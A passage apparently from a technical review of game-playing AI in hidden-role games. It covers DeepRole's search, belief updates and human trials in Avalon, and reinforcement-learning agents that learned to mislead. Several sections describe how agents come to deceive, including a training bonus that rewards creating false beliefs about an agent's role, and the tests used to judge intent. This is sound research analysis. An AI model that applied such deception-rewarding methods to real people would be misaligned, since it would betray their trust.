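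The program still has to work out what each player did, because CFR uses the probability of that action. From each observation, it deduces the action each player must have taken, given each possible version of that player's private knowledge. Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and one sabotage card comes back. If player 1 is a spy whose partner is player 4, player 1 must have played the sabotage card. If player 1 is an ordinary Resistance member, player 1 must have played success. When no sabotage appears, everyone on the team played success.

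This deduction is incomplete if players 1 and 2 are both spies and there is only one sabotage card, because either of them could have played it. Serrino and colleagues say that their extension works when the outcome reveals the hidden actions, but this outcome does not reveal them. They do not specify how the program divides responsibility between the two players.

### Deleting the impossible assignments

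DeepRole keeps a belief over all 60 role assignments. It is the belief of an onlooker who has seen every public event but nobody's role card. For a history *h* of public events and a role assignment ρ, the formula is

*b*(ρ | *h*) ∝ *b*(ρ) × *C*(*h*, ρ) × π₁(*h*, ρ) × π₂(*h*, ρ) × π₃(*h*, ρ) × π₄(*h*, ρ) × π₅(*h*, ρ)

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. The starting belief *b*(ρ) is 1/60 for every assignment. Each π is the probability that one player, holding the role and knowledge that ρ gives them, would have acted as *h* requires. The program takes these probabilities from the strategies it has just computed. *C* is 1 if ρ is compatible with *h* and 0 otherwise.

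Apart from *C*, this is Bayes' rule. Serrino and colleagues point out that poker programs don't need the extra term, because all the actions are visible. DeepRole needs it in Avalon because its search calculates each player's probability separately and never checks whether the five players' supposed actions are consistent with one another.

If a mission by players 1 and 2 fails with one sabotage card, at least one of them must be a spy, so the spies cannot both be among players 3, 4 and 5. Those three players form three pairs, and each pair accounts for six of the 60 assignments. The failure rules out these 18 assignments and leaves 42.

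Without *C*, those 18 assignments would remain possible and even gain weight. In each of them, players 1 and 2 are innocent, and an innocent player plays success with probability 1. The product multiplies the players' individual probabilities, so it gives each assignment the highest possible value, even though two success cards cannot make a mission fail.

The following figures assume that each spy on the mission sabotages it half the time, and they leave out the proposal and the vote. In the row where both players are spies, 0.5 is the chance that exactly one of them sabotages the mission.

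| Who the spies are | Assignments | Weight of each | Share without *C* | Share with *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of players 1 and 2, and one other | 36 | 0.5 | 46% | 86% |
| Players 1 and 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 8% | 14% |
| Two of players 3, 4 and 5 | 18 | 1 | 46% | 0% |

Before player 1 goes on a mission that fails, an onlooker gives them a 0.4 probability of being a spy. The correct probability afterwards is 0.57. Without deleting the role assignments that the failure rules out, the onlooker's estimate would fall to 0.31, so going on a failed mission would make a player look more innocent and the three players who stayed behind look more suspicious.

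CFR weights its results by these probabilities, so the error in the belief would also distort learning. Nearly half of what the program learned about play after a failed mission would come from situations that cannot occur.

The formula's accuracy depends on how closely the strategies in it match the way the other players act. DeepRole assumes that they act as its own search would in their place. Whitehouse's programs made the same assumption. Only *C* holds however the others play.

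### How large Avalon is

Even with one pass covering many information sets, a program can't run CFR on the whole of Avalon. Serrino and colleagues estimate its size by counting only the longest possible games. Such a game has five rounds of five proposals each, or 25 proposals. The proposer can choose any of ten teams, whether the mission takes two players or three. The five votes can fall in 32 ways, of which 16 approve the team and 16 reject it. In the longest game, the first four proposals of a round fail and the fifth passes, so each vote has 16 possible patterns. The number of histories is

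(10 × 16)²⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁵⁵

Their figure of 10⁵⁶ rounds this lower bound up. The conclusion still holds because the calculation leaves out the mission results, every shorter game and all private information, which more than make up the difference. For comparison, two-player limit poker has about 10¹⁴ information sets. Even after simplifying Avalon, Carminati and colleagues solved versions with at most 2.2 million information sets.

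Poker programs often shrink the game by merging similar situations, such as treating a bet of 105 chips as a bet of 104. Avalon offers few chances to do this because a player has only two ways to vote, and they have opposite effects. The game is large because five players vote up to 25 times, and nobody had worked out which of the resulting situations a program could safely merge.

### Looking ahead to the next proposal

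DeepRole searches only from one proposal to the next, rather than to the end of the game, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the position it reaches. DeepStack does the same in poker, where its search usually stops at the end of a betting round.

Serrino and colleagues split the game at every proposal. While a game is still going, each side has won zero, one or two missions, so there are nine possible scores. At each score, the players may be on any of five proposals, which makes 45 kinds of position, each with its own network.

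The part of the tree between two proposals is small. There are ten possible teams, and the players can vote in 16 ways that reject a team and 16 that approve it. An approved team goes on a mission, which ends with zero, one or two sabotage cards. This gives at most 10 × (16 + 16 × 3), or 640, places where the search can stop, not counting the Assassin's guess at the end of a game.

With these parts in place, DeepRole's procedure at a proposal runs roughly as follows:

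1. Start with the current belief over the 60 assignments and with all regrets at zero.
2. Use regret matching to set a strategy for every player and every kind of private knowledge.
3. Follow each possible proposal, vote and mission result to the next proposal or the end of the game.
4. At each stopping place, calculate the belief that the current strategies would produce there, delete the impossible assignments, and either read off the winner or ask the network for values.
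5. Pass the values back up the tree and add the new regrets to the totals.
6. Repeat from step 2, then average the strategies.
7. Play the averaged strategy for the role that DeepRole really holds.

When the other players act, the program updates its belief using the strategies it has computed for them. At the next proposal, it searches again from the new belief.

### From 60 win probabilities to everyone's values

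Each network takes in 65 numbers, of which five mark who is proposing and 60 make up the belief. These pass through two layers of 80 artificial neurons each, which is very small even for 2019. A third layer then gives the probability that the Resistance will win under each of the 60 possible role assignments.

The search needs a value for each of the 15 things that each of the five players might know, and a fixed calculation produces these values from the belief and the network's output. In an example from Serrino and colleagues, player 1 is Merlin, players 2 and 3 are ordinary Resistance members, player 4 is a spy and player 5 is the Assassin. This assignment has a probability of 0.15 under the belief, and the network estimates that the Resistance would have a 0.96 chance of winning. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the assignment contributes 0.15 × (0.96 − 0.04), or about 0.14, to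 each Resistance player's value and about −0.14 to each spy's.

The program then adds up the contributions that belong to the same information set. For example, if Merlin is in seat 1 and sees players 4 and 5 as spies, Merlin cannot tell which of them is the Assassin, so the value for that information set is the sum over two role assignments.

DeepStack's network predicts values directly and then adjusts them so that the players' gains and losses cancel out. A network of that kind could still give teammates contradictory values. DeepRole computes all 75 values from the same 60 win probabilities, so they are always consistent with one team winning and the other losing. When Serrino and colleagues replaced the win-probability layer with one like DeepStack's, the networks needed more training data and made larger errors on situations they had not seen. The probabilities are also easier for people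 to interpret than 75 weighted values.

CFR requires counterfactual values, which leave out the player's own probability of reaching the position. But the belief given to the network combines all five players' probabilities, and the network cannot separate them. The search records each player's own probability, so it also divides that player's values from the network by this number before using them.

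### Training from the end of the game

To learn what positions are worth, a network needs many examples whose values have already been calculated. Serrino and colleagues start with the last possible proposal, when each side has won two missions and the players have rejected four teams in a row. After this proposal, at most one vote, one mission and the Assassin's guess remain, so CFR can solve this part without a network.

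The researchers generated 120,000 situations for this position, and later did the same for each of the others. They ran CFR for 1,500 iterations on each situation and excluded the first 500 from the average. They then trained the network to predict the resulting values, holding back a tenth of the situations to check it.

CFR then solves the fourth proposal at the same score, using the finished network in place of the rest of the game. This produces training data for the fourth proposal's network, and the process works back through the scores to the opening proposal. In total, it solved 5.4 million situations in about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor. It used no records of human games.

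To create each situation, the program randomly chose which teams had gone on the failed missions and found every pair of spies that could have sabotaged them. It gave these pairs random probabilities, separately gave each player a random probability of being Merlin, and combined the two. The resulting beliefs vary widely and include many that DeepRole would never reach by playing against itself, which should help it against unfamiliar opponents.

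Drawing the two sets of probabilities separately leaves out the connections between who the spies are and who Merlin is. For example, a player who keeps rejecting teams that include player 4 looks like Merlin if player 4 is a spy, but unlucky or suspicious if player 4 is innocent. Real games have many such connections, and the networks had to handle them without having trained on them directly.

Errors can also spread, because the networks for early proposals learn from the estimates of the networks for later proposals. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) explains that in poker, DeepStack's play approaches a Nash equilibrium as its networks' predictions approach the true values, but bad predictions can produce a strategy that opponents can exploit heavily. In Avalon, even perfect predictions would not guarantee an equilibrium.

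### Where deception enters

DeepRole is rewarded only for winning, and it has no rule that a spy should let the first mission pass. Deceptive moves like this can still arise because the value of a position depends on the onlooker's belief, and a player's move changes that belief.

Suppose player 1, a spy, goes on the first mission with player 2, who is innocent. If player 1 sabotages it, the spies lead by one mission and, on the assumptions used above, the onlooker's suspicion of player 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.57. If player 1 plays success, the Resistance leads by one mission, but the suspicion falls to 0.28. The search stops at either position, and a different network evaluates each. If the networks give the spies a 55 per cent chance of winning after the sabotage and 58 per cent after the success, a spy who chooses each card half the time wins 56.5 per cent of games. Success then has a positive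 regret of 1.5 percentage points, so regret matching raises its probability.

The next iteration uses the new strategy to calculate the onlooker's belief. If spies now hold back 80 per cent of the time, a clean mission is weaker evidence of innocence and leaves suspicion of player 1 at 0.36. Holding back is then less useful, and the search may move some probability back to sabotage. Simulated opponents thus adjust to a trick that spies use too often. Plain ISMCTS could not assign the trick any value, because its simulated opponents acted as if they already knew who the spy was.

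The search also helps spies pass as innocent. In the same pass that finds a good vote for a spy in seat 1, it finds how an innocent player in seat 1 would vote. If a spy casts a vote that an innocent player rarely would, the belief formula raises suspicion of that seat, and the spy's estimated chance of winning usually falls. Whitehouse's spies had to use part of their budget on extra simulated games to get this information.

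Merlin's case works the same way, with the Assassin in the onlooker's place. Suppose ordinary Resistance members approve a spy-free team half the time, and the players have voted on three such teams by the end of the game. Of the Assassin's three candidates for Merlin, one approved all three teams and the others approved two each. If Merlin always approved spy-free teams, the first candidate would have to be Merlin. If Merlin instead rejects one spy-free team in five at random, the probability that the first candidate is Merlin drops to two thirds. The Resistance may lose a good team through these rejections when the vote is close, so the search has to weigh that loss against a better chance of surviving the Assassin's guess.

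Serrino and colleagues describe a recorded game in which this seems to have happened. A human playing an ordinary Resistance member had worked out who the spies were and grew exasperated when a DeepRole teammate kept rejecting teams with no spies. The teammate turned out to be Merlin. The researchers interpret its votes as a deliberate attempt to hide what it knew. DeepRole's design makes that plausible, but the votes in a single game could also have been ordinary misjudgements, and the researchers do not report how often Merlin rejected teams with no spies or how often spies let missions succeed.

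The same calculation affects honest play. Serrino told MIT News that after a two-player mission fails, the bot will probably not propose the same team again, because it knows the others distrust it. An innocent DeepRole player has as much reason to avoid that proposal as a spy does. Strictly defined, deception requires an intent to create a false belief. DeepRole explicitly models what an onlooker believes and predicts how each move will change that belief, but it evaluates the belief only by how it affects its team's chance of winning, not by whether it is true. For a spy, a false belief is usually more useful.

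## What DeepRole's games against programs and people showed

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in simulated games against five other programs, then let people play with it on a website for Avalon players. It was clearly the strongest program in the simulations. It is less certain that it also plays better than people, because it played only 80 games in which everyone else was human.

### The other programs

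One opponent chose its moves at random. Another, LogicBot, followed rules that the researchers wrote from their experience of Avalon. It lists the role assignments that fit everything it has seen. As a Resistance member, it picks one of these at random and proposes a team of players who are innocent in it. It approves someone else's team if the team and its proposer are all innocent in a randomly picked assignment, and it always approves the last proposal of a round. As a spy, LogicBot votes the opposite way from the Resistance, which does little to conceal its role, and it guesses Merlin at random.

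A third program used CFR on a simplified version of Avalon. It considered its own role and knowledge, the round, how many failed missions each player had joined and how many failed teams each had proposed. It ignored past votes, so it could learn nothing from a player who kept rejecting good teams. The researchers trained it for six million iterations, stopping when its play against itself began to worsen.

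The last two were the single-observer and multi-observer versions of ISMCTS, with 10,000 iterations per move. Serrino and colleagues describe them without mentioning the inference or self-determinization that Whitehouse had added, so DeepRole probably never played against the tree-search spies that could bluff.

### Who should take the fifth seat

A program's win rate in Avalon depends heavily on its teammates. Serrino and colleagues therefore fixed four of the five players and compared two candidates for the last seat, DeepRole and one of the other programs. The fixed four included anywhere from zero to four copies of DeepRole. Each group played more than 20,000 games, so the standard error of its win rate was about a third of a percentage point.

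When at least two of the other four players were DeepRole, a fifth player running DeepRole always won more often than one running the alternative program. When fewer than two were, DeepRole usually, but not always, did better than the alternative. The exceptions may occur because DeepRole assumes that others play as it would, which is least accurate when most of them are copies of a different program.

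The researchers compared several programs at once using a method from *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018). It treats the choice of program as a game in which a player's only move is to pick a program and the payoff is that program's win rate. Five players choosing among three programs can form 21 mixes, few enough for simulations to fill in the whole payoff table.

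The method then imagines a large population in which programs that win more often than average spread. If *xᵢ* is the share of players using program *i*, *wᵢ* is its current win rate and *w̄* is the average win rate, the share changes at the rate

*xᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *w̄*)

This rule is called the replicator dynamic. Suppose half the population uses DeepRole and wins 50 per cent of its games, while the other half uses LogicBot and wins 44 per cent. The average win rate is 47 per cent, so DeepRole's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points per unit of time. The win rates change as the mix changes, and the population may settle on one program or on a stable mixture.

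In a contest between DeepRole, LogicBot and the CFR program, a population of only DeepRoles was an equilibrium, and more starting mixes led to it than to any other equilibrium. Some mixes apparently led elsewhere, which fits the exceptions in the fifth-seat experiment. The ISMCTS programs were too slow for these contests, but in pairwise comparisons with them, a population of only DeepRoles was the sole equilibrium.

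Tuyls and colleagues proved that sampling errors have a limited effect on such an analysis. If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, a player at an estimated equilibrium could gain at most 2ε by switching to another program in the table. The guarantee doesn't cover programs outside the table, so a new program designed to exploit DeepRole could still beat it.

### Removing parts of DeepRole

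Serrino and colleagues used the same analysis to test whether their changes to the poker method had helped. They built one version of DeepRole without the layer that predicts win probabilities, and another that also lacked the step that deletes impossible role assignments. The full program was the strongest, and the version that lacked both was the weakest.

The deduction step therefore helps, at least in a program without the win-probability layer. The researchers did not test a version with the layer but without the deduction step. They compared the versions by their replicator dynamics and did not report how many percentage points each part added to the win rate.

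Another contest compared versions of DeepRole that ran 10, 30 or 100 iterations of CFR before each move. Versions with more iterations did better overall, in that more starting mixes of players came to be dominated by them. But any version could stay dominant once nearly everyone used it. A lone player with 100 iterations, for example, did worse among players with 10 than another player with 10 would have. Playing the same way as one's teammates can apparently help more than extra calculation, which matters for the games with people.

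### The trial on ProAvalon

People played with DeepRole on ProAvalon.com, with up to four copies of it in a game. Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games with at least one person and one copy of DeepRole. The people knew which players were programs. They could chat freely, but DeepRole sent no messages and ignored theirs.

The table compares DeepRole with a human in the same seat. Each entry gives the win rate in per cent, its standard error and, in brackets, the number of results.

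| Other four players | Role in the fifth seat | DeepRole | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRoles | Resistance | 34.4 ± 0.7 (4,500) | 25.6 ± 1.5 (856) |
| DeepRoles | Spy | 65.6 ± 0.9 (3,000) | 57.8 ± 2.0 (595) |
| DeepRoles | Either | 46.9 ± 0.6 (7,500) | 38.8 ± 1.3 (1,451) |
| Humans | Resistance | 51.4 ± 8.2 (37) | 40.3 ± 1.5 (1,005) |
| Humans | Spy | 67.4 ± 7.1 (43) | 59.7 ± 1.9 (670) |
| Humans | Either | 60.0 ± 5.5 (80) | 48.1 ± 1.2 (1,675) |

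An average player wins less than half of these games because the spies win most of them and only two of the five players are spies. The Resistance won 34.4 per cent of games among five DeepRoles, but that figure is not an estimate of the equilibrium value, which Carminati and colleagues later calculated.

The largest samples count each player's result separately, so a five-person game contributes five results, and the 1,675 results come from 335 games. Since teammates win or lose together, five results from one game carry less information about a role than results from five separate games. Adjusting for this raises the standard error for each role in the all-human games from 1.5 or 1.9 points to about 2.7. In the all-DeepRole games, the adjusted standard error is about 1.2 points. The comparisons below use these larger figures.

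### One person among four DeepRoles

When a person replaced one of five DeepRoles, that seat's win rate fell by 7.8 percentage points as a spy and 8.8 points as a Resistance member. These differences are more than three and more than four standard errors, respectively, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

DeepRole learned by playing against itself, so it is best adapted to playing with and against other DeepRoles. The person had to work with unfamiliar teammates and had nobody to talk to. These results show that people fit into a group of DeepRoles less well than another DeepRole does, not necessarily that they are worse at Avalon.

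### One DeepRole among four people

The games DeepRole played with four people are a better test of the broader claim, because it was the only player that wasn't human. It did better than a human in both roles, but it played too few games for the results to be conclusive.

As a spy, DeepRole won 29 of 43 games, compared with about 26 expected at the human win rate. The gap of 7.7 percentage points is about one standard error, and luck alone would often produce one that size. As a Resistance member, DeepRole won 19 of 37 games, compared with about 15 expected at the human rate, a gap of 11.1 points or about 1.3 standard errors. If DeepRole's true advantage as a spy is 7.7 points, it would have needed nearly 300 games in that role for the gap to reach two standard errors.

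The result is strongest when the roles are combined, with DeepRole winning 60.0 per cent of its games against 48.1 per cent for humans, a difference of about two standard errors. But part of this difference arose because spies win more often and DeepRole was a spy in 43 of the 80 games, compared with the 32 expected under the rules. An imbalance this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred samples. Reweighting DeepRole's win rates in the two roles to the expected two spy games in five gives an overall rate of 57.8 per cent. This reduces its advantage over humans from 11.9 points to 9.7, or about 1.7 standard errors.

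DeepRole was probably at least as good a teammate and opponent as the average person in these games, and may well have been better. All four comparisons by role favored DeepRole, but the data from games with four people are also compatible with no advantage. People were also not randomly assigned to games, so those who chose to play with a program may have differed in skill from those in the all-human games.

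Public accounts made stronger claims. MIT News reported that DeepRole "consistently outperformed human players" in more than 4,000 rounds against them. That number appears to count every game in the study, since the 2,189 mixed games, 1,500 games among DeepRoles alone and 335 among people alone add up to 4,024. Blum (2019), in *Friend or foe?*, an article for the MIT research centre where two of the researchers worked, called DeepRole's play superhuman. Serrino and colleagues described the people as avid players, but had no other measure of their skill and did not test DeepRole against known experts. One reviewer of their paper for the conference NeurIPS described DeepRole as surpassing human performance, and none of the three published reviews questions the sample size.

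### When its beliefs found the spies

Serrino and colleagues checked DeepRole's beliefs against the true roles by tracking the probability it gave to the real pair of spies when it played as a Resistance member with four people. This probability rose quickly towards certainty in games where three missions succeeded, but DeepRole often failed to identify the spies in games where three missions failed.

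A correct belief probably helped to win those games, since it helps DeepRole decide which teams to reject. But when people play informatively, their roles are easier to infer and the game is easier to win, so sorting games by outcome exaggerates how much DeepRole's inferences contributed. The curves are also based on at most 37 games.

To remove DeepRole's influence on play, the researchers also ran it as an observer in games among five people. It received everything one Resistance member saw and did but made no decisions. The probability it assigned to the true pair of spies still rose as the games went on, and again rose faster when three missions succeeded.

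This is encouraging for a program whose model of other players came entirely from self-play. Some deductions about roles need no such model, though. If DeepRole goes on a two-player mission as an ordinary Resistance member and the mission fails, its partner must be a spy. That rules out three of the six possible pairs of spies. If all six were equally likely before, the probability of the true pair doubles from a sixth to a third. Serrino and colleagues do not separate such deductions from what DeepRole inferred from votes and proposals.

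### Two Merlins

Some ProAvalon players posted videos of their games with commentary, and Serrino and colleagues discuss two of them. One shows the game in which a DeepRole Merlin exasperated its human teammate by rejecting teams without spies. If those votes were meant to hide Merlin's identity from the Assassin, they were deception by the majority side, and they also misled an ally, who took Merlin for a player unable to see the obvious.

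West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, doubt that the votes were a disguise. They built a program on top of DeepRole, watched many of its games, and found that ordinary Resistance members played by DeepRole also delayed approving the right team, often until the last possible proposal, even when everybody knew who the spies were. Merlin then has no secret knowledge left to hide, so a sensible Assassin should ignore the delay.

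The details of the game partly support them. The first two missions had failed and the third had succeeded, so the spies needed one more failure to win. A spy on the fourth mission would have sabotaged it and ended the game, so its success proved that all three team members were innocent. Rejecting the same team in the last round could therefore no longer protect Merlin. Rejections in the fourth round might have protected Merlin, who still knew more then than the others could be sure of. But by Serrino and colleagues' account, the human's other teammate seems to have rejected good teams as well.

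The delays probably happen because they don't seem to hurt the Resistance's chances. If DeepRole's networks predict that the Resistance will win whether it approves a team now or two proposals later, neither vote builds up much regret, and the choice between them becomes almost random. The delay can still lose games, because each extra proposal is another chance for someone to approve a bad team. West and Fendt also saw Resistance members reject the fifth proposal of a round, which means the spies win the game.

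However, ordinary members' mistakes don't show why Merlin rejected good teams. Merlin hides its role by voting as they would, so if they often reject good teams, Merlin must too in order to stay hidden. One test would be to train another DeepRole on a version of Avalon without the Assassin's guess. If its Merlin approved good teams more often, the need to hide would explain the difference.

In the other game, a human played Merlin and a DeepRole agent played the Assassin. The human repeatedly proposed teams without spies, which an ordinary Resistance member would be unlikely to do so reliably. The missions succeeded, but the Assassin identified the human as Merlin and the spies won.

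A single correct guess is weak evidence, since a random guess among the three Resistance members succeeds a third of the time. Chuchro found that human Assassins succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time in five-player games on ProAvalon, played with two more special roles. An account called WhoaWhoa gives a rate of 40 per cent for five-player games in *Avalon*, a collection of logs from another site. Serrino and colleagues do not report how often DeepRole's Assassins were right.

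### Playing in silence, as a known program

Because DeepRole was silent, it could not defend itself, explain a vote or warn its teammates about a spy, and it missed whatever the others revealed in chat. People also knew which player it was, so they could learn its habits from one game to the next. West and Fendt found such a habit in its spies, which were too quick to reject a round's last proposal or approve teams they would never have approved as Resistance members.

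But being unable to speak also helped DeepRole when it played as a spy. A human spy has to keep up a story under questioning and may slip. DeepRole never had to make a false claim, and its silence gave other players no reason to suspect it because everyone knew it could not speak. Players could have held silence against the agent that Takata and colleagues disguised as a person. People may also have attributed an odd vote by a DeepRole spy to a quirk of the program, when they would have questioned a human about the same vote.

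The trial cannot show which effects were larger. Finding out would require games in which people also played silently or did not know which player was the program.

Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of DeepRole's creators, told MIT News that it had worked well with people "while only observing player actions", although one might expect such games to need complicated communication. Chuchro's work gives this some support. A simple classifier that saw only the proposals, votes and mission results named Merlin correctly in 45.9 per cent of games, about as often as human Assassins who could also follow the chat. However, the classifier and the humans were mostly right about different games. In one set of 455 games, the human was right in 205, the classifier in 208 and both in only 96, which is roughly the overlap one would expect if their successes were unrelated.

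DeepRole also benefited indirectly from the conversation it ignored, because when four people discuss a failed mission and then vote, their votes reflect that discussion. The trial shows that one silent player can do well in a group that talks, but it doesn't show how well the Resistance would do if nobody talked.

In 2025, West and Fendt extended DeepRole so that it could talk. Their program, Avalocution, fills in about 100 sentence templates, each of which requires the speaker to have a certain level of confidence. For example, a player must be 90 per cent sure that a team is innocent to say that it contains no spies, but only 30 per cent sure to call it an interesting choice. To work out what a player believes, Avalocution takes DeepRole's public belief and deletes the role assignments in which that player is a spy. It does this even for players who are spies, so every player talks like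 an ordinary Resistance member.

A spy running Avalocution can make a false claim without any rule for lying. It may announce that a team it is on has no spies, because an innocent player in its position would believe that. Unlike the planning agents of Eger and Martens, it does not choose what to say for its effect on listeners.

Thirty students each played three games with these talking DeepRoles, and 73 per cent agreed that the messages had influenced their own proposals and votes. Most of the students, however, had little experience of Avalon. West and Fendt did not report win rates, so it remains unknown whether speaking helped DeepRole win. DeepRole still could not understand replies, an ability that 63 per cent of the students chose as one of the improvements they most wanted.

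## Reinforcement learning agents that learned to mislead, 2020 to 2022

DeepRole could search ahead because its designers gave it the rules and because Avalon breaks into short stretches between proposals. Games in which players walk around a map for hundreds of steps are much harder to search. In the early 2020s, researchers trained agents for such games with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a great many games and changes according to the rewards it receives. Wang and Kaneko had already trained a Werewolf agent this way in 2018, but only to choose its targets.

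Many such agents learn by a method called policy gradient. After an action *a* in a situation *s*, the program shifts the network's parameters in the direction

*Q*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses the action, ∇ log π is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and *Q* is an estimate of the reward that follows. Training makes actions more likely if high rewards follow them and less likely if losses do.

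The formula has no term for other players' beliefs, so a misleading action becomes more common only if reward tends to follow it. In a long game, that reward may come hundreds of steps later and depend on many other actions, so an agent may never discover that deception would increase its reward.

### Paying an agent to mislead

One remedy is to reward deception directly, which Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) tried in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. They designed a game called Rescue the General, in which a blue team tries to rescue a general, a red team tries to kill him, and a green team has its own goal. Players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

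The deceiving agent has a model of what the others believe about its role and estimates how each action would change those beliefs. On top of the reward from the game, it receives a bonus:

bonus = −log ρ

The quantity ρ measures how much the action strengthens belief in the agent's true role. With a single observer, Bayes' rule gives ρ = P(*a* | *s*) / P(*a*), where *s* is now the agent's true role and both probabilities are the observer's estimates.

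Suppose player 1 is red, and an observer gives this a probability of 0.4. Player 1 then takes an action that the observer expects from red players 20 per cent of the time and from other players 60 per cent of the time. The observer's overall probability for the action was 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.44, so ρ is 0.2 / 0.44, or about 0.45. The observer's probability that player 1 is red falls to 0.18, and player 1 earns a bonus of 0.79. If player 1 had done the opposite, which the observer expects from red players 80 per cent of the time, the bonus would have been −0.36.

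A red player who really does act this way 20 per cent of the time therefore averages 0.2 × 0.79 − 0.8 × 0.36, or about −0.13. Bayes' rule implies that a red player's average bonus cannot be above zero if the observer knows exactly how often red players take each action. Against such an observer, a red player does best by acting exactly as the other roles would, which conceals its role perfectly and gives it an average bonus of zero. It can average more only if the observer's estimate of how red players act is wrong or out of date. When the observers are also learning, this advantage should shrink as their estimates improve.

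Because of the logarithm, the bonuses from successive actions add up to a total that depends only on the observer's first and last beliefs, so an agent can't gain by repeatedly revealing its role and hiding it again.

Aitchison and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the bonus by their game scores and by what the other players believed. Agents with the bonus misled the others about their roles and scored better. A shift in beliefs together with a better score is direct evidence of deception in the functional sense, and few other experiments with these games measured both. But because the bonus rewards agents for creating false beliefs, an increase in those beliefs mainly confirms that the training worked.

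The higher score is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that misleading people would help a team win. It still doesn't completely isolate the effect of deception, because the bonus gives an agent feedback throughout the game, which might also help it learn other things faster. A bonus of similar size and frequency but unrelated to beliefs would be a good control.

### When winning is the only reward

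Without the bonus, the green team learned to deceive but the red team did not. A reward for winning can therefore be enough to produce deception, though it was not enough for red, which had the more obvious reason to hide. Red may have had trouble learning to connect an early misleading move with a much later result, or it may have learned a way of playing that needed no disguise. Comparing the teams cannot show why red did not learn to deceive, because they also had different goals.

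The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws the same distinction more generally, between agents whose training objective includes deception and agents that become deceptive unintentionally through training. Its examples of the first kind include agents that hide their goals. These agents keep an observer uncertain for as long as possible by choosing actions consistent with several goals, as a walker might take a path that leads towards two houses. Aitchison's bonus goes further, because it continues to reward the agent after the observer has moved from uncertainty to a firm belief in something false.

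The distinction also matters for deciding whether an agent intended to deceive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception by behaviour alone. An agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the agent does not share that belief. In the paper's main example, a defender defends whether it is strong or weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which it is stays away. The test for intention is to suppose that the attacker would stay away whatever the defender did. A weak defender would then retreat. Since it defends only because this keeps the attacker away, it intends that effect.

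An agent with Aitchison's bonus comes close to passing this test by design. If nothing it did could change the others' beliefs, the bonus would disappear, and the agent would have no reason to give up points in the game for it. The agent also represents those beliefs, which the strict reading of deception requires. Unlike DeepRole, it gains from another player's false belief even if that belief doesn't help it win. As with Eger and Martens's planners, however, the designers chose the goal.

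There is no such shortcut for the green agents. Someone would have to put them among players who never react to suspicious behaviour and see whether the agents' misleading behaviour stops.

Few researchers have defined deception this precisely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of it. The paper also places Aitchison's method in its lowest risk category, because the method has almost no validity outside its own game. That seems right for the trained agents, whose moves only have meaning in Rescue the General. The formula is easier to use elsewhere, since it needs only a model of an observer's beliefs.

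### An impostor on a spaceship

Agents in *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) received no reward for misleading anyone. The game resembles the video game *Among Us*. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells from the corners of a two-dimensional ship and deposit them in the middle. One Impostor, who knows everyone's role, has a short-range beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game. Each player sees only a small area around itself.

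A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees an attack, or after 200 time steps without a vote. The players move to a separate room for 25 steps, where they can only vote or abstain. They see one another's votes from the previous step and can keep changing their own. Anyone with at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins once only one Crewmate is still active.

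Each member of the winning team received 4 points, and each member of the losing team lost 4. Smaller rewards helped the agents get started, such as a quarter of a point for picking up fuel and one point for freezing a Crewmate.

Kopparapu and colleagues ran their training ten times, each for a billion steps. In five runs the Impostor came to win mostly by freezing Crewmates, in three the Crewmates won by voting out the Impostor, and in two they won mainly by delivering fuel. The researchers call these outcomes equilibria, though not in the game-theoretic sense. Once one side wins quickly, the other gets too little useful experience to learn a counterstrategy, so training stays at that outcome.

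The Crewmates needed two kinds of help during training to do even this well. Part of each network received the true roles and used them to estimate how well the game was going. The network was also trained to predict who the Impostor was from its memory of the game. Neither kind of help was available in the test games. With a standard network trained without either, all ten runs ended with the Impostor winning by freezing Crewmates.

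The error on the practice task is the closest thing to a measure of belief. It is a cross-entropy, here essentially −log of the probability that a Crewmate's network assigns to the true Impostor. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Crewmates are thus trained to lower the same kind of quantity that Aitchison's bonus rewards a deceiver for raising.

In runs that the Crewmates went on to win, this error fell early in training, but by the end it was similar in all three kinds of run. Kopparapu and colleagues presume that the Impostors had improved. If so, the Impostors may have learned to look innocent, but the error alone can't establish this because the Crewmates were changing too. The researchers could have tested the idea with the copies of the agents they saved throughout training, by playing early Crewmates against later Impostors. Any rise in the error would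 then have to come from the Impostors' behaviour.

One agent always played the Impostor and the same four always played Crewmates, with only their colours shuffled between games. A Crewmate could therefore learn to recognise that agent by its habits, much as AIWolf agents could over a hundred games, without learning how impostors behave in general.

### Partners, witnesses and a botched attack

Kopparapu and colleagues studied the agents' behavior by counting how games ended at different points in training, watching recordings, and measuring distances and votes. Crewmates learned to keep away from other players, and in some runs they learned to work in pairs or to vote accurately for the Impostor. In some runs the Impostor attacked only Crewmates who were alone.

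The evidence that Crewmates formed pairs comes from ten games they won mainly by delivering fuel. The researchers paired the two Crewmates who stayed closest together, then paired the other two. Both pairs stayed close, and partners tended to cast the same final vote. The second pair's closeness and the matching votes are better evidence of partnership than the first pair's closeness, because sorting players by distance guarantees that the first pair will look close even if everyone wanders at random. These findings don't show that partners exchanged information, since two players standing together see the same things and may vote alike for that reason.

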